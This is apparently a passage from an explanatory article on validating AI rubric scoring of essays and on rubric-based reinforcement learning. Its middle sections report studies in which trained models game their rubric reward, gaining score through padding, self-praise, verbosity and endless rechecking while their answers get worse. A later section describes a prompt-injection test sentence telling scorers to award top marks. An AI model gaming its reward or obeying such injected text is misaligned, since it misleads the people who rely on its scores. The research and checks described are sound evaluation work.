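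Cahill and colleagues, two of whom worked at ETS, built a detector that distinguished BABEL essays from genuine ones without error. It flagged only 76 of 434,656 real exam responses, and human markers had already given all 76 the lowest score or judged them impossible to score. In *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater*, Perelman replied that the detector solved a problem that did not exist, because BABEL was a research tool that students could not use. He had argued that a student could add the same features to any incoherent essay, which a detector for BABEL's own output would not prevent.

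Current models are much harder to fool with padding. Walsh and Ivan (2026), in *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, tested their company's scoring system for short answers about difficult situations at work or college. The system uses GPT-5-series models to look for relevant behaviour in an answer and a formula fitted to human ratings to turn the findings into a score from 1 to 5. They altered 545 answers and scored them again:

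| Change to the answer | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 3.11 |
| Repeating the whole answer | 2.82 |
| Restating the scenario, which made answers 77% longer | 3.12 |
| Adding a stock sentence about being respectful and non-judgmental | 3.28 |

Repeating the text had raised an earlier neural scoring system's scores by an average of 0.93 points on a six-point scale, but in this experiment it lowered them. Answers to the wrong question lost far more. The experiment did not include BABEL essays, and the original answers averaged only 54 words. Still, a scorer that penalises repetition and irrelevance is unlikely to give nonsense 5.4 out of 6. The stock sentence is a more realistic problem, despite its small effect, because any student could memorise it and it would look sensible to a marker.

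### What a Korean rubric rewarded

Sensible, fluent text can also get a high total score for reasons the total doesn't show. In *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays*, Park and Han (2026) analysed scores for 30 Korean argumentative essays, six by school students and six each by GPT-4o, Solar, Qwen2 and Llama 3.1. Three undergraduates in Korean language and literature scored every essay on 16 criteria worth 100 points in total.

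| Criterion | Maximum | Student average | Model average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling and standard usage | 10 | 5.28 | 10.00 |
| Register suited to the genre | 5 | 1.39 | 4.86 |
| Sufficient evidence | 5 | 1.89 | 3.94 |
| Creative content | 10 | 4.44 | 1.39 |
| Natural Korean phrasing | 5 | 3.89 | 2.71 |
| Creative wording | 10 | 1.39 | 0.64 |
| **All 16 criteria** | **100** | **53.44** | **71.79** |

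Spelling and register accounted for 8.19 points (44.7%) of the models' 18.35-point lead. Readers gave model essays the maximum spelling score all 72 times and the maximum register score 70 out of 72 times. Without those two criteria, the models would still have led by about 10 points out of 85, partly because their essays had more evidence and better paragraphs.

The students had the highest average of the five groups for creative content and natural phrasing, and tied with Qwen2 for creative wording. But the readers hardly agreed on these criteria. For a single reader's score, the intraclass correlation was 0.09 for phrasing, 0.16 for creative wording and 0.19 for creative content, compared with 0.61 for the total score. One reader found every model's phrasing more natural than the students', and another found the reverse.

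The students' lead in creative content is also fragile. The rubric allowed only 0 or 10 points, and the students got 10 in 8 of their 18 ratings, while Qwen2 got it in 5. Changing three ratings could have erased the difference. With only six student essays, two from each school level, the study can't show that Korean pupils are more creative than models or that models write better overall. The readers' opinions of AI writing may also have influenced the scores. They had helped to write the rubric after seeing which earlier essays came from models, and they guessed the author of each essay while scoring it.

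A study this small can show only how one rubric produced one result. Half the rubric's points were for expression, compared with 10 out of 45 in the official framework the readers based it on. Under this rubric, a student who wanted a higher total would do better to have a model correct the spelling than to look for an original idea.

Karjus and colleagues found an even clearer ceiling effect in Estonia. They had GPT-4.1 write 20 school-leaving essays, and a GPT-based scorer gave 19 of them the full 27 points, while real students' essays averaged 18.2. The scorer may be biased towards text like its own output. Even if the scores were accurate, a rubric on which nearly every essay gets full marks cannot distinguish a competent essay from an excellent one.

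### How a rubric score becomes a reward

Nobody had trained those models on the rubrics that scored them. AI developers now do this deliberately, because many questions have no answer that a program can check. In mathematics a program can compare the model's answer with the correct one, but medical advice needs some other kind of feedback. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used rubrics to supply it. They had language models write a separate rubric for each of about 40,000 medical and scientific questions, usually working from a reference answer. Training then repeats four steps:

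1. The model writes several responses to one question. Gunjal and colleagues used 16.
2. An AI scorer, in their case GPT-4o-mini, decides which criteria each response meets.
3. A program adds the weights of those criteria and divides by the total weight. The result is the *reward*.
4. The program compares each reward with the average for that question. It then adjusts the model to make the above-average responses more likely and the below-average ones less likely.

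The earlier rubric for advice on closing the main street gave 5 points for making a recommendation, 3 for addressing deliveries and 2 for addressing disabled access. Suppose a model writes four responses, none of which invents a traffic figure. The last column below is each response's reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. This value determines how strongly training reinforces the response.

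| What the response covers | Reward | Reinforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and deliveries | 0.8 | +1.41 |
| Recommendation only | 0.5 | 0 |
| Deliveries and access, but no recommendation | 0.5 | 0 |
| Access only | 0.2 | −1.41 |

The model learns from differences in reward within the group, so it would have learned nothing from this question if all four responses had earned the same reward. The two middle responses count as equally good, although one of them never answers the question.

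Gunjal and colleagues also tried a holistic version, in which the scorer reads the whole checklist and gives one score from 1 to 10. This version worked best overall.

### What rubric rewards improve

Rubric rewards can produce substantial gains. In one comparison, Gunjal and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 3,500 HealthBench questions and tested it on 1,000 others:

| Training method | HealthBench score |
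|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Reward from an overall score without a rubric | 23.9% |
| Reward from an overall score, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubrics, without reference answers | 32.0% |
| Human-written rubrics | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubrics, with reference answers | 35.9% |

Rubrics that a model wrote from a good answer were about as useful as rubrics written by people, and cost much less. GPT-4o-mini scored the answers both in training and in the test, so part of the improvement may reflect biases in its scoring. But rubric training also improved results on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions with fixed correct answers. Accuracy was up to 7% higher, in relative terms, than with training on an overall score.

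Rubrics can help even where a program can check the final answer. *Reward and Guidance through Rubrics* (2026) reports average improvements of 7.0% in mathematics, 5.4% in physics and 8.4% in chemistry over training on checked answers alone.

Writing seems to benefit most from rubric training. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), ordinary rubric training raised Qwen3-4B's score on a writing benchmark from 49.2 to 64.6, and its average over seven benchmarks from 39.2 to 45.6. Two AI judges that saw no rubric preferred the trained model's writing to the untrained model's in at least 98% of comparisons. However, the same model's medical advice got worse even as its scores rose, as the paper's title indicates.

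### Higher scores and worse answers

A model can earn more reward without improving if it exploits the scorer's mistakes. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, deliberately introduced such mistakes to study this. They trained Qwen3-4B on a rubric score plus a bonus for one irrelevant feature, such as praising its own answer. In six of eight runs, the model learned to exploit the feature, and its reward kept rising while the score without the bonus stalled or fell. Ordinary rubric training raised its HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4, but training with the self-praise bonus lowered it to 36.1. The model started exploiting the features after 68 to 478 training steps, and did so sooner when a feature already tended to appear in its better answers.

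Real scorers also make mistakes. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B with GPT-4o-mini as the scorer and had three much stronger models check the verdicts. Early in the medical training, the three models unanimously rejected 39% of the criteria for which the response had newly gained credit. Later in the training, they rejected 65%. GPT-4o-mini often gave credit for a criterion when the response met only part of it, a mistake that Peng and colleagues also found in stronger scorers.

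*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tracked the scores that two models gave Qwen3-8B during its training. On difficult medical questions, the score from GPT-4o-mini, the scorer used in training, kept rising, to 72%. The score from Claude Sonnet 4.6 peaked at 31.2% after about 240 steps and then declined. On science questions, the score from Claude fell by more than 21 points from its peak.

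A better scorer doesn't solve the problem if the rubric is incomplete. Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the medical training with GPT-OSS-120B as the scorer, whose verdicts matched the strong models' about 92% of the time. The strong models chose the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but chose the untrained model's on 78.4% when they judged without it. On seven-point scales, the trained model's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

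This result is easy to understand because about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded a response for containing something, and less than 9% depended on whether its claims were true or on what it left out. A rubric writer can list the facts an answer needs, but not every way it might be wrong or long-winded. The judges were all language models and might share a bias against long answers, but length was not the only fault, since the number of false claims also rose during training.

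*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* shows the same reversal with criteria that doctors wrote and the researchers kept out of training. The 4B model's score on HealthBench's detailed rubrics rose from 26.6 to 32.1 after training. Its score on the doctors' criteria, which include whether a reply states an emergency referral clearly, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When told "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria for that prompt.

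The researchers could see the cause before any training, when they edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical questions and rescored them. Naming a checklist item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points on average, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. Any developer could run this test on a new rubric before spending money on training.

If a mathematics rubric gives credit for visible checking, a model can score higher by checking endlessly. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, found that a rubric-trained model rewrote and rechecked the same steps over and over in 48.1% of its attempts at problems from a mathematics competition, often without finishing.

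### Remedies

The remedies researchers have tried reduce the damage but don't remove it. The figures below come from different tests, so only the two figures in each row are comparable.

| Remedy | What it was tested on | Ordinary rubric training | With the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger scorer (Mahmoud) | Best HealthBench score | 29.3% | 31.6% |
| Dropping random criteria at each step (Yang) | Science answers, late in training | 50.4% | 57.4% |
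| Grouping criteria (*Scoring Higher*) | Doctors' criteria | 26.0 | 36.8 |
| Attaching criteria to steps (Xie) | Attempts stuck in loops | 48.1% | 26.5% |

Xie and colleagues had the scorer match each criterion to a step of the solution, so that training could reinforce good steps and discourage bad ones within the same attempt. They also kept the reward for a correct final answer separate. Average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks was 3.57 points higher than with ordinary rubric training, so in this case the changes made rubrics more useful as well as safer.

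Grouping stops easy criteria from making up for a hard one. If the street rubric gave 8 points for a recommendation and deliveries together and nothing for either alone, the response with no recommendation would get 0.2 instead of 0.5. But a response with a good recommendation and nothing about deliveries would also get none of those 8 points. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, each group also had a condition that cancelled its points, such as delaying urgent care. Limiting the length of answers barely helped, which suggests that the way the points were added did more harm than length. But a single holistic score for the unchanged checklist did as well as the new groups, at 36.7, and both results were far below the untrained model's 54.1.

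Yang and colleagues randomly left out 30% or 50% of each rubric's criteria at every training step, so that no single trick would always work. This slowed the decline in quality, while giving extra weight to the criteria on which responses differed most made the decline worse. On science questions, though, stopping training at the peak would have worked better than dropping criteria, because the model trained without this remedy peaked at 67.5%, while the one trained with it scored 57.4% late in training.

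Deciding when to stop training requires a measure that training has not targeted, but scoring with Claude cost about 20 times as much as using the training scorer. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper signal. The model writes answers with the rubric in its prompt, and a program compares how likely the model is to write those answers with and without the rubric. The difference shrinks as the model learns the rubric. In all four of their main runs, it was smallest within 100 training steps of when the strong models' scores peaked.

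Other researchers work directly on the rubric's gaps. *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence* (Xia, Xu and Shi, 2026) found that scores on some parts of a rubric fell while the total rose. The researchers compared responses with one another separately on each part and used overall preferences to find missing criteria. They report more stable training and generally better responses. *RubricArmor* (2026) describes repairing a rubric's defects before training begins.

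A developer can also train a model to imitate good answers instead of using rewards. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, imitation raised the score on the doctors' criteria to 66.3, above the untrained model's score, and did about as well on HealthBench as the grouped rubric. But it lowered accuracy on multiple-choice medical exam questions from 65.2% to 59.5%, whereas the grouped rubric did not lower it. Imitation was the worst method in Gunjal's experiment, so the result evidently depends on which answers the model copies.

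## What evidence justifies relying on AI rubric scores

The evidence needed to justify relying on AI rubric scores depends on how the scores will be used. A teacher who uses an AI scorer to comment on drafts can tolerate errors that would be unacceptable in an exam. In an influential approach developed by the measurement specialist Michael Kane, every use of a score is treated as an argument with several steps, each resting on assumptions that evidence can support or refute. Burstein and LaFlair (2024), in *Where Assessment Validation and Responsible AI Meet*, link this approach to AI ethicists' principles for responsible AI.

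### From a response to a decision

Suppose a school wants to use Amira's street essay to decide whether she should join an advanced writing class. Kane's argument for that decision has four steps:

| Step | What the school has to believe | How an AI scorer could undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring: from the essay to a score | Her 7 reflects the qualities in the rubric | It credits her with evidence she never offered |
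| Generalisation: from one score to her usual score | She would get about 7 on another question or another run | Her score depends on the run or the topic |
| Extrapolation: from her usual score to her ability | Students who score well can also argue a case elsewhere | It rewards polish that is little help in a real argument |
| Decision: from her ability to a place in the class | Students at her level gain from the advanced class | It is least accurate near the pass mark |

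Evidence for one step does little to support the others. If an AI scorer gives an essay the same score a thousand times, that supports part of the second step, but a scorer that only counted words would be just as consistent. Most research on AI scorers measures agreement with human markers, which mainly provides evidence for the first step.

*Validity Arguments for Constructed Response Scoring Using Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues, 2024) sets out what evidence a testing organisation should collect for different kinds of scorer. Older scoring software is trained to predict human scores, often from features that experts chose to match the rubric. If the human scores are sound, part of the argument for them also supports the software's scores. A language model that is only given a rubric has no such connection to human scores, so the organisation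 has to establish one.

For the scoring step, Casabianca and colleagues want a written justification for the choice of model and prompt, a comparison with human scores, and an expert review of responses at every score level. For generalisation, they want repeated scoring over time. For extrapolation, they recommend comparing the scores with other parts of the test and with outside measures. For the decision, the evidence includes consequences, such as changes in teaching or in who gets admitted, and whether these differ between AI and human scoring. They warn that, because of all this work, an off-the-shelf model may save less money than it appears to.

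They applied their own list to GPT-4, using writing tasks from three tests: the GRE for graduate admissions, Praxis for future teachers and TOEFL for learners of English. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so its scores are mostly of historical interest, but the gaps in the evidence are still instructive. The researchers had not repeated the scoring at different times, compared the scores with the multiple-choice sections, or studied off-topic answers, and their sample was too small to compare groups of test takers. They concluded that the evidence was too weak to use GPT-4's scores on their own. ETS's older e-rater also agreed with human markers more closely than GPT-4 did on all three tests.

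A small sample can give a misleading picture of how well AI scores agree with human scores. GPT-4's scores correlated with human scores at 0.61 across a set of 339 TOEFL essays. On a smaller set of 123 essays with a second human score, GPT-4 correlated with that score at 0.79, while the two human scores correlated at only 0.70, so GPT-4 looks better than a human marker on the smaller set alone.

Under the prompt, GPT-4 had to give 0 to any answer that would frustrate a high school English teacher. Bad spelling might frustrate a teacher even in a well-argued essay, so this instruction could introduce construct-irrelevant variance even if the model followed it faithfully, and no agreement figure would reveal the problem. GPT-4 also had to output the score before the reasons for it, so the reasons could not have guided the score. Content experts still judged the reasons accurate for 65% of the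 responses they reviewed.

### A practical order for the checks

A school or exam board could work through the following checks, starting with the ones that the others depend on:

| Check | Failure it can catch |
|---|---|
| Two people independently score a sample | People cannot apply the rubric consistently either |
| Compare AI and human scores on each criterion | Errors that cancel out in the total, and harshness on one criterion |
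| Score the same responses several times | Results that depend on chance |
| Change one quality at a time | A halo effect, or a criterion that the scorer ignores |
| Compare groups of writers | Errors that fall mainly on one group |
| Compare scores with an outside measure | Close agreement with people about the wrong thing |
| Repeat the checks after a model update | A change in the standard that nobody announced |

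The two people should score a random sample of real responses without seeing each other's scores or the AI's. If their scores for evidence differ widely, the school needs to fix that criterion before it can blame the model. The sample also has to be separate from the responses used to write the prompt, because a prompt adjusted to fit 50 essays will look better on those 50 than on new ones.

Even when a school compares AI and human scores on each criterion, averages can hide errors. On the GRE and Praxis, Casabianca and colleagues found that GPT-4's median score was one point higher than the human score for essays that people had scored 1, 2 or 3, and one point lower for those they had scored 6. Such errors can partly cancel out in an average over the whole sample, but a table of AI scores for each human score makes them obvious.

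Repeated runs matter most near a pass mark, where a one-point change alters the result. Averaging several runs reduces only the random part of the error. Setting the temperature to 0 doesn't guarantee identical scores. Casabianca and colleagues found that their fine-tuned Llama model was perfectly consistent at that setting, but GPT-4 was not.

The fourth check is a finer version of the reversal tests that researchers have used on yes-or-no criteria. If the school removes the traffic counts from Ben's essay, his score for evidence should fall and his score for organisation should stay the same. It is hard to change one quality without affecting others. When Huang and colleagues asked a model to damage only an essay's spelling and punctuation, it also removed capital letters at the start of sentences, which a scorer could treat as a grammatical fault. Their raters identified the damaged quality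 every time, but they had been told that there was only one. A better test would ask people to score both versions of the essay on every criterion, without telling them what had changed.

The school should also check whether changes that deserve no credit raise an essay's score. Casabianca and colleagues inserted a sentence telling the scorer to ignore its instructions and award the highest score, a trick called *prompt injection*. It worked on some models but not others. Ordinary essays wouldn't reveal this weakness, because honest students don't write such sentences.

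### Comparing groups of writers

A difference between two groups' average scores doesn't prove that the scorer is biased, since one group may have written better essays. The usual check is whether the gap between AI and human scores is larger for one group than for another. But this can mislead when a scorer avoids very high and very low marks, as many do. Imagine a scorer that follows one rule for everybody:

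AI mark = 60 + 0.3 × (human mark − 60)

A group with an average human mark of 65 gets an average AI mark of 61.5, while a group with an average of 55 gets 58.5. The stronger group loses 3.5 marks and the weaker one gains 3.5 because the AI compresses the scale, even though it treats equally good essays alike. The stronger group can still fairly complain, but the remedy is to correct the compression rather than look for prejudice against that group. Comparing writers with the same human score distinguishes compression from prejudice fairly well, though errors in the human scores can leave a small gap between the groups even when the AI is not prejudiced.

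The human scores may also be unfair. If teachers and an AI scorer penalise a dialect equally, the gap between their scores will be the same for every group, so Casabianca and colleagues want organisations to check the human scores for fairness too. A school could also run a test that doesn't depend on anyone's scores being right, by translating an essay from dialect into standard English, keeping the argument unchanged, and checking whether the score for argument changes.

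A random sample may contain hardly any essays from small groups, and a finding of "no significant difference" based on ten essays is nearly worthless. The school can deliberately collect more essays from these groups for this check.

### Looking outside the rubric and over time

Up to this point, nearly every check relies on the rubric or on people who used it. An outside measure could be marks in a classroom debate, or a ranking by judges who have never seen the criteria, obtained through comparative judgement. The school should calculate the same correlations for human scores, because the comparison between them is more informative than either figure alone:

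| Invented correlations | Human scores | AI scores |
|---|---|---|
| With a grammar test | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| With marks in a debate | 0.5 | 0.2 |

In this example the AI scorer seems to measure command of English more than argument, even if it agrees reasonably well with the human markers. Debating is an imperfect outside measure because it also depends on confidence and quick thinking, but those skills should affect both columns.

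After a model update, the simplest check is to rescore a fixed set of old responses. ETS already does this with human markers and calls it *trend scoring*. If this year's essays average half a point less than last year's, the students may be weaker or the scorer harsher. If the old essays also lose half a point on rescoring, the scorer is the likely cause. The average can miss some changes, because an update could make the scorer harsher on evidence and more lenient on organisation. Casabianca and colleagues say that the fixed set needs replacing when the population of test takers changes. They consider models accessed through an outside company's online service unsuitable for keeping scores consistent over the long term, because the company decides when to withdraw a version.

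Duolingo's *DET Technical Manual* (2025) describes a different approach for the Duolingo English Test, an online exam that universities use for admissions. Before a major update, the company freezes the test's core code and holds back advertising that might attract a different mix of people. It then compares scores from just before and just after the change, including those of people who take the test twice. This can reveal effects on real results that a small fixed set of answers would miss. Rescoring old answers is still useful, though, because the average may not change if the scorer becomes harsher just as stronger students arrive.

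Developers who score AI output can use the same sequence. The groups would be the competing models, since an AI scorer may give higher scores to text that resembles its own. The outside measure could be doctors' choices between pairs of medical answers, made without a rubric. A developer who changes scorers halfway through a comparison also has to rescore the earlier answers, or the newer model may win only because its scorer gave higher scores.

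### The teacher-hiring study

Rubin and Grissom (2026), in *Leveraging Large Language Models to Assess Short Text Responses*, carried out many of these checks with 200 aspiring school principals in Tennessee. One question asked them to choose between a teacher who had an excellent record of raising achievement but whom parents complained was too strict, and a popular teacher with weaker results. The researchers had 188 written answers, averaging 49 words, and 124 longer answers from interviews.

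The researchers wrote detailed rubrics with instructions and examples for both people and models. They set aside a quarter of the responses for developing the prompts. Six models then scored the rest with three kinds of prompt: instructions alone, instructions with examples, and examples with step-by-step explanations. The researchers checked whether the models followed the required format, how much their scores varied, how closely they matched human scores, and how uncertain they were.

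The table shows intraclass correlations between model scores and average human scores for 141 of the written answers. Each model's score is an average over 10 runs.

| What the rubric measured | People with each other | Best model and prompt | GPT-5 with the fullest prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strength of the reasoning | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.63 |
| Which teacher the writer preferred | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
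| Hiring priorities, such as achievement | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

The models did best at identifying which teacher the writer had chosen. Reasoning was the only category in which no model matched the agreement between people. The comparison also favours the models, because it measures their agreement with an average of human scores but measures human agreement between individuals. If two people scored each answer, a model that agreed with each of them as well as they agreed with each other would reach an agreement with their average of about 0.84 for reasoning, 0.89 for preference and 0.63 for priorities. The best results for preference and priorities still exceed these figures, but the shortfall on reasoning doubles from 0.05 to 0.10.

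All six models also scored reasoning too generously. On a scale from 1 to 5, people gave an average of 2.88, while the models' averages ranged from 3.12 to 3.38. Rubin and Grissom report that GPT-5's averages differed from the human ones by only 5% of the scale across all items, which would be 0.20 points on a five-point scale, but its average for reasoning differed by 0.46 points. The 5% figure understates the gap on reasoning, the item that required the most judgement, because it includes many yes-or-no items on which the averages were closer.

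The researchers scored the development responses 50 times and found that about 10 runs gave a stable average. They also recommend using disagreement between runs to choose answers for people to check. The models' own confidence ratings worked poorly, since about 90% of them fell between 0.6 and 1. But checking only the answers with unstable scores would miss consistent mistakes, so people should also check some with stable scores.

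Their advice on how many answers humans should score is too optimistic. They found that scoring between 8% and 30% of the answers, or roughly 11 to 42, brought the estimated agreement within 5% of the figure for all 141. But they averaged the results of 50 samples of each size, whereas a school will draw only one. With a single sample of 30 answers and a true correlation of 0.74, the estimate could easily fall between 0.52 and 0.87. Even with 141 answers, the range is about 0.65 to 0.81.

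Rubin and Grissom found no significant evidence that the models treated writers differently by race or sex than human scorers did. But about 87% of the participants were white, so probably only about 18 of the 141 answers came from people who were not. With so few, the margin of error on the difference between the two groups is about half a standard deviation of the gap between AI and human scores. The study could therefore have missed a moderate racial bias, though probably not a very large one.

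The researchers asked whether models could replace human scorers, and they say they did not set out to test validity. The study did not examine whether either set of scores identifies people who will hire good teachers. In Kane's terms, it supports the scoring inference and part of the generalisation inference. A school district that wanted to choose principals with these scores would still need to track how well some of the participants hire teachers once they are in the job.

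### Giving each measurement one route to the score

All six models in the hiring study scored directly from a rubric. The Duolingo English Test instead lets each measurement from a language model count towards only one named part of writing, as Huang and colleagues describe. Madnani, Mulcaire and Cai (2026), who set out the design in *Scoring Writing & Speaking on the Duolingo English Test*, write that direct scoring by a neural network "cedes both control and verifiability".

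Duolingo names four parts for writing and gives an example of a measurement for each:

| Part | Example of a measurement |
|---|---|
| Content | How similar in meaning the answer is to the question |
| Coherence | A rating from 0 to 6, predicted by a language model trained on experts' ratings |
| Vocabulary | The share of advanced words |
| Grammar | How deeply the parts of a sentence nest inside each other |

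Scoring the four parts separately gives the provider more control over errors. If the parts had equal weights and an essay full of unnecessary rare words got a vocabulary score two points too high, the overall score would rise by half a point. If a model scored the essay directly, the same words might raise the overall score by two points, and nobody could tell afterwards how much of the rise came from vocabulary. With separate parts, the provider can see which one changed and correct it.

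Some systems built from separate measurements lack this protection. In the Estonian exam study, Karjus and colleagues also tested a statistical scorer that used 108 measurements of language. Some of these counted towards several criteria, and the measures of spelling and grammar errors counted towards all of them, so careless spelling can lower the content score too. The researchers acknowledge that this overlap is not ideal, though it helped them see which measurements were related to which scores.

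Using a measurement for only one part of the score doesn't prove that it measures that part. The coherence rating comes from a model trained on human ratings, so it may reproduce any halo effect in them. The share of advanced words is only an indirect sign of good vocabulary. A writer who chooses plain words well may lose points, and students who know about the measurement can add longer words to raise their score.

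Duolingo's writing scores correlate with human scores at 0.85, and human scores correlate with each other at 0.87. In its validity argument, the company infers from this that its scorer uses the same qualities as human raters and gives them the same weight. That doesn't follow, because students who write grammatically also tend to have larger vocabularies, so a scorer that gave grammar too much weight could have much the same correlation. The scorer's named parts and their weights would be better evidence. Duolingo's *Scoring Guide for Teachers, 2026* (2026) also says the AI agrees with people about 85% of the time, which seems to be the correlation restated as a percentage. But a correlation of 0.85 is compatible with almost any rate of exact agreement, including zero.

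The measurements can also miss things, so the shopkeeper's diary would get no credit for its humour unless one of them happened to detect it. A total would also credit a fluent answer to the wrong question, so Duolingo checks separately for off-topic and repetitive answers and gives them very low scores.

Cushing (2025) makes a broader criticism in *Testing Academic Language Proficiency*, which compares Duolingo's test with TOEFL. She argues that committing to generate and score questions automatically limits how fully a test like Duolingo's can represent academic language. TOEFL has longer reading and listening passages and asks test takers to combine information from several texts. ETS, which owns TOEFL and competes with Duolingo, published the comparison. ETS also uses AI to score speaking and writing, according to its *TOEFL iBT Test Specifications* (2026), so automated scoring alone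 can't explain the difference. The choice of tasks matters at least as much, because no scorer can measure how well test takers compare sources if the test never asks them to.

Universities deciding whom to admit can use Duolingo's published standard error for the overall score, which is 4.38 points on a scale from 10 to 160. Ignoring rounding, an applicant whose true level is five points above a university's minimum would score below it about one time in eight. A university could reduce such mistakes by looking at other evidence for applicants near the minimum. Duolingo's own analysis found that the overall score predicts a person's true level in reading, writing and listening better than the separate score for each skill does. The company reports the separate scores anyway because universities want them and governments require them.

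### What the rules require

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 classifies systems intended to evaluate learning outcomes, at any level of education, as high-risk. Their providers must manage risks, check data quality, keep technical documentation and logs, make human oversight possible, and achieve appropriate accuracy. The Act exempts some systems that play a supporting role, and its introductory text gives the example of one that checks a teacher's past grading for inconsistencies without replacing the teacher's judgement. This category does not cover AI developers who use one model to score another's answers, because they are not evaluating anyone's learning.

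Under the original Act, these duties were to begin on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until 2 December 2027 at the latest for this category, so an exam board's deadline depends on the amending law.

In 2024, England's exams regulator, Ofqual, stated that using AI as the sole marker of students' work would not comply with its rules, which require human judgement in marking. This applies only to the qualifications that Ofqual regulates, so it does not cover a teacher's comments on homework.

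Combining human and AI scores is one way to keep people involved. ACT, an American testing organisation, has used its scoring software since October 2022 to supply one of the two scores for essays in its international programme (Wood, Nam and Li, 2026, *CRASE5® for ACT Writing Technical Report*). The human and AI scores can be compared on every essay, so a sudden change in either should show up quickly. This check requires the person to score independently. If a marker sees the AI's score first and merely approves it, that may satisfy a requirement for human involvement, but it is not evidence that the score is right.
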